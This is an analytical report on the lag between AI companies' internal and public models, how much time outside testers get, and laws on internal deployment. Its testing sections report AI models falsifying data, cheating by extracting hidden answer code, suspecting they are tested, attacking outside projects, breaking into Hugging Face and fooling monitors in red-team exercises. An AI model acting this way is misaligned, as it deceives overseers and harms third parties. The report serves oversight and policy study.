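Capability improves in jumps, so the formula gives the average gap over time rather than the gap on a given day. Suppose a company finishes a model every 100 days, each 8 points better than the last, and releases each one 50 days after finishing it. The public is then 8 points behind for the first 50 days of each cycle and level with the company for the next 50. The average gap is 4 points, which equals the rate of improvement, 0.08 points a day, times the 50-day lag.

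Progress had also accelerated before late 2025. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, a change that roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models such as o1. If 15.5 points a year was typical after that speed-up, the earlier rate was about 8, and the seven months between GPT-4's pretraining and its release amounted to about 4.8 points. At 28.8 points a year, a company builds up the same gap in 60 days. This comparison is only approximate because it mixes the two scales, but it suggests that a lag that looks short by the standards of 2023 may not be.

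### How much faster progress has become

The 28.8 figure depends on where Anthropic splits the data. If the split is at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the rate rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, and a 105-day lag is worth 19 points. But that higher rate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the model's jump as probably an outlier. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

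Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists reasons why the jump might not last. It could be chance, or Anthropic could have been catching up after trailing on ECI. Anthropic might also have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times larger.

Later data make a one-time jump less likely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's assessment, which also uses scores for Anthropic's unreleased models. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against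 one of Todd's explanations.

The estimate changes a lot with the method. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The table shows what each figure would mean for a 60-day lag, starting from the old rate of 15.5 points a year and the old gap of 2.5 points.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Gap after 60 days, points | Lag that keeps the gap at 2.5 points |
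|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 2.8 | 55 days |
| All developers | 1.4 | 3.6 | 43 days |
| Bottom of METR's interval | 1.5 | 3.8 | 40 days |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 4.8 | 32 days |
| Top of METR's interval | 2.8 | 7.1 | 21 days |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 7.4 | 21 days |

METR suggests two reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that the true figure is around 2, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

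Outsiders can't check that judgment because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), takes METR to be implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be reading too much into METR's comments, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both very uncertain about it.

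### The gap at Anthropic in 2026

METR's assessment charts Anthropic's public and internal models, placing each internal model at the date when most employees could use it. In the November 2026 post *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to calculate the gap between the public and internal models for each day from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 after accounting for the period when Fable was off the market. Another variant of the calculation gives 4.5.

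We can check this against the formula by solving for the lag:

lag = 5 points ÷ 28.8 points a year = 0.17 years, or about 63 days

Brinton's other two figures give 57 and 68 days, which are plausible because they fall between the 42 and 105 days for Mythos Preview. The average gap is smaller than the 8.3 points that a constant 105-day lag would produce, partly because the best public model improved when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 while holding Mythos Preview back. The check is weaker than it looks, though, because the rate and the gap both come from Anthropic's AECI scores, so an error in those scores would affect both.

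Five points is a noticeable difference, slightly less than the 5.4 points on Epoch's scale between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time. According to Epoch documentation cited in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a 5-point rise in ECI used to correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. If AECI points were worth about the same, Anthropic's staff were on average using models that could handle tasks twice as long as the public's models could.

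Individual scores are uncertain by about as much as the gap. Epoch's confidence intervals are 147.3 to 157.3 for Opus 4.5 and 152.4 to 163.1 for Opus 4.6, so they overlap by almost 5 points. Brinton's average also covers only Anthropic, and someone who could buy a better model from another company was less than 5 points behind.

### What a single score leaves out

Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* says that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify, and METR is also unsure how well its estimate applies beyond well-specified tasks. The difference in everyday usefulness could therefore be smaller than the 5-point gap suggests.

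Other omissions make the gap look too small. According to METR, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and a test can't show how far apart two models are once both score close to 100%. Benchmark scores also largely leave out differences in how much computing power users have. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary customers and can therefore do much more with the same model. If that is even roughly right, a company's staff would still have an advantage even if the company released everything it had.

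An average also hides differences between abilities. For example, a general index would show most of the gap closing on the day Fable 5 was released, but the gap in hacking hardly closed because of the model's filters.

Another weakness of AECI is that Anthropic chooses the benchmarks. The company may train its models harder for its internal tests than for public ones, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* mentions that the writer Ramez Naam tried to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale, which made the jump look smaller, but the conversion may contain errors. Anthropic's scores can still show whether its own progress is speeding up, as long as it doesn't change how it trains for the tests.

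### The wait until anyone can copy the ability

A company that sells access to a model can still block dangerous requests, ban users or withdraw the model. It can no longer control access to an ability once someone else publishes an open-weight model that has it, because anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computers and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. The time between a model's release and that of an equivalent open-weight model is therefore a second delay, during which software maintainers, hospitals and governments can prepare.

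Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

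Eight points in four months is about 24 points a year. Between June 2024 and November 2025, the best score on Epoch's scale rose by about 17 points a year, so the closed models seem to have improved about 1.4 times as fast in 2026. That ratio matches METR's figure for all developers, but the averages are so rough that the match may be a coincidence.

If a company's staff use a model for 105 days before the public gets it, and an open-weight equivalent follows four months later, about seven and a half months pass between the first internal use and the first uncontrolled use. At 28.8 points a year, the company's own models would by then be about 18 points better than the open-weight one.

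Releasing a model probably shortens the second delay, because competitors can use it in their research or train their own models on its answers (distillation). That is a reason to hold models back. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls faster AI research by others "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. It still tentatively concludes that release is usually better, partly because companies can block requests for help with frontier AI research.

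### Will the gap widen?

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to grow in both points and days. Faster progress would widen it in points, and changes in what a company loses and gains from a release would widen it in days.

Before a release, a company has to build filters and user interfaces, work with cloud providers and lawyers, and train the model for things that customers want but its researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This takes effort away from building the next model. Patel also thinks releases could become unpopular if each one threatens another group of workers, and that companies might fear a government reaction. The benefit of releasing also falls, because a company that expects to reach superintelligence first would earn far more from that than from selling its current models for a few extra months.

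The AI Futures essay warns that safety efforts could also widen the gap. Companies and governments often apply their tests and delays to public release, while the company keeps using the model to develop a better one. In the group's *AI 2027* scenario, only the leading company and a few officials see how fast AI is improving, and the public's models are months behind, which is one reason nobody takes effective action. The essay accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but argues that a long delay followed by a big jump could leave society less prepared than a series of smaller steps would.

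Researchers leaned the same way even before Mythos Preview. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025, and asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected companies to release them, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or government intervention.

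The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned limited computing power. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do $1 million worth of AI researchers' work. The team invited 182 people, of whom 25 agreed, and recruited many of them because they had written about AI that improves itself or because other participants recommended them, so they were not a random sample of the field.

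Ten interviews also included the main counterargument, that AI companies need money. A startup founder pointed out that these companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and need growing revenue to persuade investors. "Holding a model back is expensive," the founder said, particularly if competitors are selling theirs. Competition is also why Buck and Anders expect the lag to shorten for now.

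Companies could also do some of both by selling a smaller model trained on the answers of a larger one that they keep to themselves. Customers would get frequent releases and the companies would earn revenue, but the gap could still widen.

Recent news suggests that staff distrust of the models may also delay releases. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some staff think this is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and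 that it might slow down or hold back.

Patel argues, much as Anthropic does, that a model too untrustworthy to release to the public is also too untrustworthy to build its successor, and proposes a rule based on this. Without such a rule, a company that loses confidence in a model has a reason to postpone its release but can keep using it internally. The rule could stop safety doubts from widening the gap, because they would delay internal research too.

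The case for a wider gap is stronger, because the gap can widen without the lag getting longer. To keep the gap the same, competition would have to cut the lag almost in half if METR's main estimate is right, or by more than a quarter if the estimate for all developers is right. Competition might do that for ordinary abilities such as writing and office work, where customers can easily switch companies. It is much less likely to do so for hacking and biology, where companies deliberately delayed access in 2026.

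## How much time outside testers get

Outside testers usually get only a small part of the time a company spends with a finished model. The median external testing window, the number of days they have with the model before release, is about six working days among published cases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 working days or more as the appropriate period for most tests.

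### The steps of an outside evaluation

The company first gives the testers access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training. They normally use it over the internet, so the model stays on the company's computers. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and answered a questionnaire.

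Next, the testers set the model up to do its best, a step called elicitation. They write prompts, connect the model to tools and try to remove anything that hides its abilities. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version intended for launch refused, while the railfree version got the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested. A tester with only the launch version would not have learned whether the model could do the task.

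Then the testers run the tasks. SecureBio used four sets of knowledge questions, three sets of long computer tasks, and conversations between the model and its own biologists. For the automated tasks,

running time = the longer of (hours of model work ÷ attempts at once) and (the longest single attempt)

Suppose a test has 200 tasks and the testers want six attempts at each, averaging two hours per attempt. That is 2,400 hours of model work, which takes one day if 100 attempts run at once and ten days if only 10 do. Testers often share a single connection with a cap on its use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, so they may get through much less testing in a week than the length of their access suggests.

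More connections don't shorten a single long attempt. OpenAI reports that in one of its own tests, GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser and another 12 to adapt it to the official release, even though it could split the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

The number of runs matters most for rare behavior. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, a tester with time for only 100 runs would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

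The testers then read the results, because a high score can come from cheating and a low one from a refusal or a broken tool. AI can do some of this reading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to search GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose.

Finally, the testers write up their findings. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had seen confidential information. METR understood the review as a check for secrets and did not change its conclusions.

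| Step | What shortens it | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Accounts ready on the first day | The company's own preparation |
| Setting up the model | Tools from earlier tests | Learning how the new model differs |
| Running tasks | More attempts at once | The longest single attempt |
| Reading results | AI that screens the records | People checking the doubtful cases |
| Writing up | Starting the draft early | The company's review |

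### How long the windows have been

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has the most complete list of testing windows. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results. Most entries include a quote from the system card or the tester's report. The table below adds two later models, with data from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and from METR for Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

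| Model | Release | Tester | Window | Working days, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | August 28 to September 9 | 8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | September 3 to 9 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | "15 days" or "three weeks" | 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | July 10 to August 1 | 17 |
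| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Under a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | November 4 to 14 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from November 13 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

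The two figures for o3 and o4-mini, from OpenAI and METR respectively, agree if OpenAI counted only working days.

The EU code dates from July 2025. The AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations also gives a minimum of 20 business days, but describes that much time only as often necessary for substantially new systems. Twenty business days is four weeks, close to the FDA's 30-day wait before a drug trial.

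None of the thirteen testing windows reached 20 working days. GPT-5's came closest. METR got access exactly four weeks before the release but delivered its preliminary results after about 17 working days.

These cases may not be typical, since testers and companies often don't publish how long a test lasted. GPT-5.6 Sol is missing from the table, for example, although OpenAI describes tests of it by METR, AISI, Apollo, SecureBio and the security company Irregular. METR lists the access it had but not for how many days.

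It is hard to tell whether testing windows are shrinking. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks. The longest periods on miclchen's list are the oldest. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, and outsiders tried versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch. But those people were looking for problems in models that were still changing, not formally evaluating nearly finished ones. METR's own windows rose from 5 working days in early 2025 to 17 that August, then fell to 9 or 10. These are too few cases to establish a trend, though the two shortest windows in the table are from 2026.

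*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that testers with three weeks or less can run public benchmarks and basic attacks, which find the obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed. By this standard, almost every testing window in the table was long enough only for these basic checks.

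With a longer window, the company has to supervise the testers for longer and may have to delay the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company that can't give testers more time could partly compensate by giving them more information or deeper access. For example, testers who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word need fewer repeated runs to get a reliable result.

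A 20-working-day window also doesn't have to add 20 working days to the wait. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before its partners got it. If outside testers had started on the same day as the staff, they could have finished 20 working days of tests two weeks before the partners got access. If a company starts the tests only when everything else is ready, they do add four weeks, which is about 2.2 AECI points of progress at Anthropic's recent rate.

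The main objection to starting tests early is that the model keeps changing. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version tested may differ too much from the one released. Testers can reduce this risk by preparing on an early checkpoint and repeating the important tests on the last one. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and based its main results on the one it understood to represent the launch version.

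The protections around a model can change late too. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that the final version blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks its testers had verified. AISI could not check this itself, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A long testing window would have helped only if it left some days at the end for the final version.

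### The assessment Apollo didn't give

Anthropic gave Apollo Research one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26, then released the model on February 5. Apollo has indicated that its testing time was shorter than the 12 days between first access and launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. AISI had three working days with the model, and its American counterpart, CAISI, had one week.

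Some of the outside scrutiny of Opus 4.6 came after its release. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. METR (2026) reviewed the version dated February 11 and published its review on March 12, five weeks after the release.

Apollo made a different choice with GPT-6 Astra in September. It had three days, and a high-capacity connection for only two of them, but it ran tests in six simulated settings and let OpenAI publish the results. Some results looked good, such as Astra's 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, compared with 36 in 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41% of runs at one of its higher reasoning settings and 51% at the highest. Because of this suspicion and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behavior were not substantial evidence about the model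 either way.

When testers decline to report, it is clear that the testing was inadequate, but the public doesn't learn what they did find. Apollo's approach to Astra was more informative, as long as readers consider the low rate together with the warning.

A short test is much better at finding a problem than at showing that there isn't one. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. A tester needs to see only a few such attacks to know that something is wrong. There is some doubt about these results because Astra often considered that the setting might not be real.

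### Why better models take longer to test

To find a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it can do. As the time horizon grows, METR needs longer tasks.

| Model | Date | Time horizon, hours | Interval, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 | 1.25 to 5.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 | 8.5 to 55 |
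| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | June 2026 | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | June 2026 | Over 270 | not given |

METR published the first figure with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Four months later, its estimate for Mythos Preview was about six times as long, but the testing windows had not grown.

The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same data. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied mainly on scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term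 trend to judge that the model was not far beyond others.

Testers can't build long tasks during the window. Someone has to write each task, and an expert has to do it so that the testers know how long it takes a person. A 160-hour task would take an expert 20 business days at eight hours a day, which is the whole window. Testers can build tasks in advance, but then they have to guess how capable the next model will be.

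Good tests also stop being useful quickly. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, although OpenAI thinks the model may have seen some of the flaws before. Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that making one hacking benchmark harder would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

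AISI's work on Astra suggests that long tasks are the first tests to be dropped. AISI studied whether people could monitor the model by reading its reasoning. It completed four tests that didn't involve long chains of actions, but couldn't complete the ones that did. It therefore knows that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, but knows less about whether Astra could escape monitoring during real work.

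Some of the time pressure on testers may be temporary, because AI can help read the results and perhaps write the tasks. But METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that better models can also make the results harder to read, because testers have to find out which successes are real.

### Testing outside the window

Some of the longest and deepest work by outside testers happens outside the testing windows before release. For its first Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation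 (*Progress Report*, 2026).

Outsiders have also worked inside the companies. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week projects, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. At Anthropic, a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR's study at Anthropic later in the year lasted 11 weeks.

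METR thinks regular assessments of a whole company are a much more promising way to judge the risk that AI acts against its developer's wishes than tests of one model at release. One reason is that a model with fewer visible faults may only have learned to hide them. To find out whether it has, testers need deep access to the company's systems, which METR thinks a traditional test before release can't provide.

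The other reason is that a model can do harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, argued that release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims would do damage during training or internal tests. This argument supports METR's advice to test models before wide internal use, but it applies only to what a model does on its own. Customers can still start misusing a model for hacking or biology only once it is released, so work inside companies can't replace tests before release.

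Testing can also continue after a release. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, and said it would keep testing during this preview. SecureBio used the time to check the model's biological safeguards. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. A limited preview therefore gives testers more time while far fewer people can misuse the model than after a general release. Tests after general release are less useful, since the company can only repair the model or withdraw it.

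Almost all of this depends on the companies' consent. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side", and he attributes short testing windows and limited access to that dependence. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it free access and computing credit. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on private information. METR supports this kind of arrangement as an experiment, but warns that the public shouldn't rely on it as formal oversight.

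## Laws and proposals that set a waiting time

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with regulating new technologies, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, so many businesses and customers depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

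The dilemma is mildest when people know that a technology works but few rely on it yet. Scientists used that period well with recombinant DNA, writing guidelines about six years before the first medicine made with it. A short lag between lab and market leaves less time for this. New York enacted the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, in December 2025, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. In the meantime, Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally, gave it to partners and released a related model to the public.

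Internal deployment makes the problem worse, because a company's staff can come to depend on a model before anyone outside knows it exists. Lawmakers can avoid having to react to each new model by setting a waiting time in advance. How much that helps depends on which event starts the waiting time, how long it lasts, and whether the rule covers models that only the company uses.

### The laws and the events that start their clocks

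California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a transparency report before publicly deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It sets no minimum number of days between the report and the release, so a company can publish the report and release the model at the same time.

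Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), so the transparency report doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company. But large developers must publish a description of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also review their assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally", and send the state a confidential summary of the risks every quarter. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, so a model could go through that whole period between two summaries, which are about 91 days apart.

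New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions as California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and both states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York also requires large developers to register with the state before developing or operating a frontier model there, and to renew the registration every two years.

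The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2025, and a code of practice explains how companies can comply. A company that signs the code must give regulators a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results when it places the model on the market. The closest thing to a waiting time is the 20 working days the code allows for outside testers.

It is less clear whether the EU rules cover internal deployment. The AI Act also applies to a system that a company puts into service "for own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that using a model to speed up commercial development would qualify for this exemption. They conclude that the Act probably covers most models in serious internal use in the EU, although nobody has tested this. If a model stays internal, though, regulators mainly receive the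 company's general safety framework, which the code defines as a "high-level description" of its procedures.

The US federal government has no comparable law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A company could provide much less than 30 days' access and still meet the order's terms. The period is counted back from the release date, so it never starts for a model that is never released.

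In September, President Trump and six AI companies also signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It too is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, Kanchwala reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time | Internal deployment |
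|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, transparency report | Access for a third party | Due before deployment, no minimum wait | Not covered |
| SB 53 and RAISE, internal-use summary | The calendar | Every quarter | Covered, in confidence |
| SB 53, incident report | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Covered |
| RAISE, incident report | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | Covered |
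| EU code, model report | Placing on the market | Due at that point | General framework only |
| US order of June 2026 | Release, counted backward | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Not covered |

None of these rules makes a company wait a fixed number of days before using a new model internally. By contrast, the 30-day wait for drug trials comes before the first person takes the drug, years before anyone can buy it.

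### Three gaps in the coverage of internal deployment

Kwon and Casper examined the California, New York and EU rules together with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a federal bill introduced on the day SB 53 became law. They found the same three gaps in all four, to different degrees.

The first gap is unclear scope. Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. The word could refer to how long staff have used a model, how many of them use it, or how much they rely on its work. Under AIREA, a developer that fails to cooperate with government evaluations may not deploy its model, but "deploy" means releasing it outside the developer's custody. The prohibition therefore has no effect on a company that uses its model only internally.

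*AI Behind Closed Doors* gave a more hopeful reading of the wording in 2025. It reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that most could be read to include internal deployment, because "deploy" often means more than public release. Lawmakers in California and New York then defined the term narrowly and dealt with internal use in separate clauses. The narrow definition settles whether internal deployment counts for the transparency reports, but the other provisions still rely on the vague word "extensively".

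The second gap is that assessments happen at fixed points. A company that sells a model has to keep it fairly stable for its customers, but it can change an internal model every day. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system's abilities may be substantially different, but the company may not have had to report anything, because it decides which changes are big enough to matter. The EU code is better because it requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially, for instance because the model has more tools, but the developer still judges whether a change is material.

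The third gap is that regulators don't know which internal models exist. When a model is on sale, they can learn about it from customers, researchers and journalists. Under AIREA, the government could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but it would first have to know that the developer had a model worth asking about. New York's registry would help by identifying the developers, though it doesn't list their models. California protects some employees who report problems, and their reports may be the most likely way for regulators to hear about a dangerous internal model.

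These findings are from January 2026, before Mythos Preview. That case supports them, because the public first learned of the model from a data leak rather than through any of these laws.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for a vetted group of organizations. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both. They returned on July 1, after 19 days.

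According to Quartz, Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other organizations had already spent thousands of hours trying to break the models' safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all of them. More testing before release therefore might not have prevented the withdrawal.

The episode is partly an exception to the Collingridge dilemma. The government could act quickly after release because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled and customers had used them for only three days. It could not have withdrawn an open-weight model. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the controls may have delayed Anthropic's internal use of Fable but did not delay development.

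An export control used as a waiting rule is hard for a company to plan around, though, because no published event starts the wait and nobody knows in advance when it will end. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the combination of orders and requests a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

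### Did Anthropic break its own 30-day rule?

Companies also set deadlines for themselves. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires it to publish regular risk reports and to update the analysis in between. If it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, it must publish a discussion of how the risks have changed. If it determines that a model in internal use poses "significant risks" beyond those of its public models, it must publish an update within 30 days.

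Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the company published its risk discussion 42 days later, on April 7. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* examines whether that was too late.

The 30 days start when the company decides that a model qualifies, and the policy doesn't specify when it has to decide. If Anthropic had decided on February 24 that the model qualified, the deadline would have been in late March. Anthropic didn't miss the deadline if it decided on about March 8 or later, or never decided that the model qualified.

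It is also unclear whether Mythos Preview qualified. Anthropic judged the risk from a misaligned model to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Claude Opus 4.6, whose analysis the post includes, considers that enough, because the policy compares the model's risks with those of public models. The post's writer is less sure and leaves the question open, because "significant" could refer to the absolute size of the risk, and a very low risk is arguably not significant.

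The case on public deployment is stronger. Anthropic treated the April 7 announcement as the trigger, even though the model was going only to selected organizations, some of which had already had it for several weeks. If giving the model to more than 40 additional organizations was a public deployment, giving it to the first group, which included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, seems to have been one too. The post concludes that Anthropic probably broke this requirement, although the policy doesn't define public deployment.

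The early access also means that those partners waited less than the 42 days between the start of internal use and the announcement.

A few weeks' delay in publishing a document probably did little harm. The more serious problem is that a company can postpone the deadline by postponing its own decision. Anthropic could fix this by starting the 30 days on the first day of wide internal use, a date it already records.

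### A wait before a model helps build the next one

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He gave details on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei (2026)), which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general pacing of the frontier.

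The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend it substantially. Unlike the laws above, this rule would apply directly to internal deployment and to AI development, the use that worries people most.

Other parts of the plan would address the gaps in existing laws. According to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) commentary on the essay, companies would have to assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or goes into internal use. The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases, and evaluators inside companies would have access similar to that of employees. Regulators would then know which models exist.

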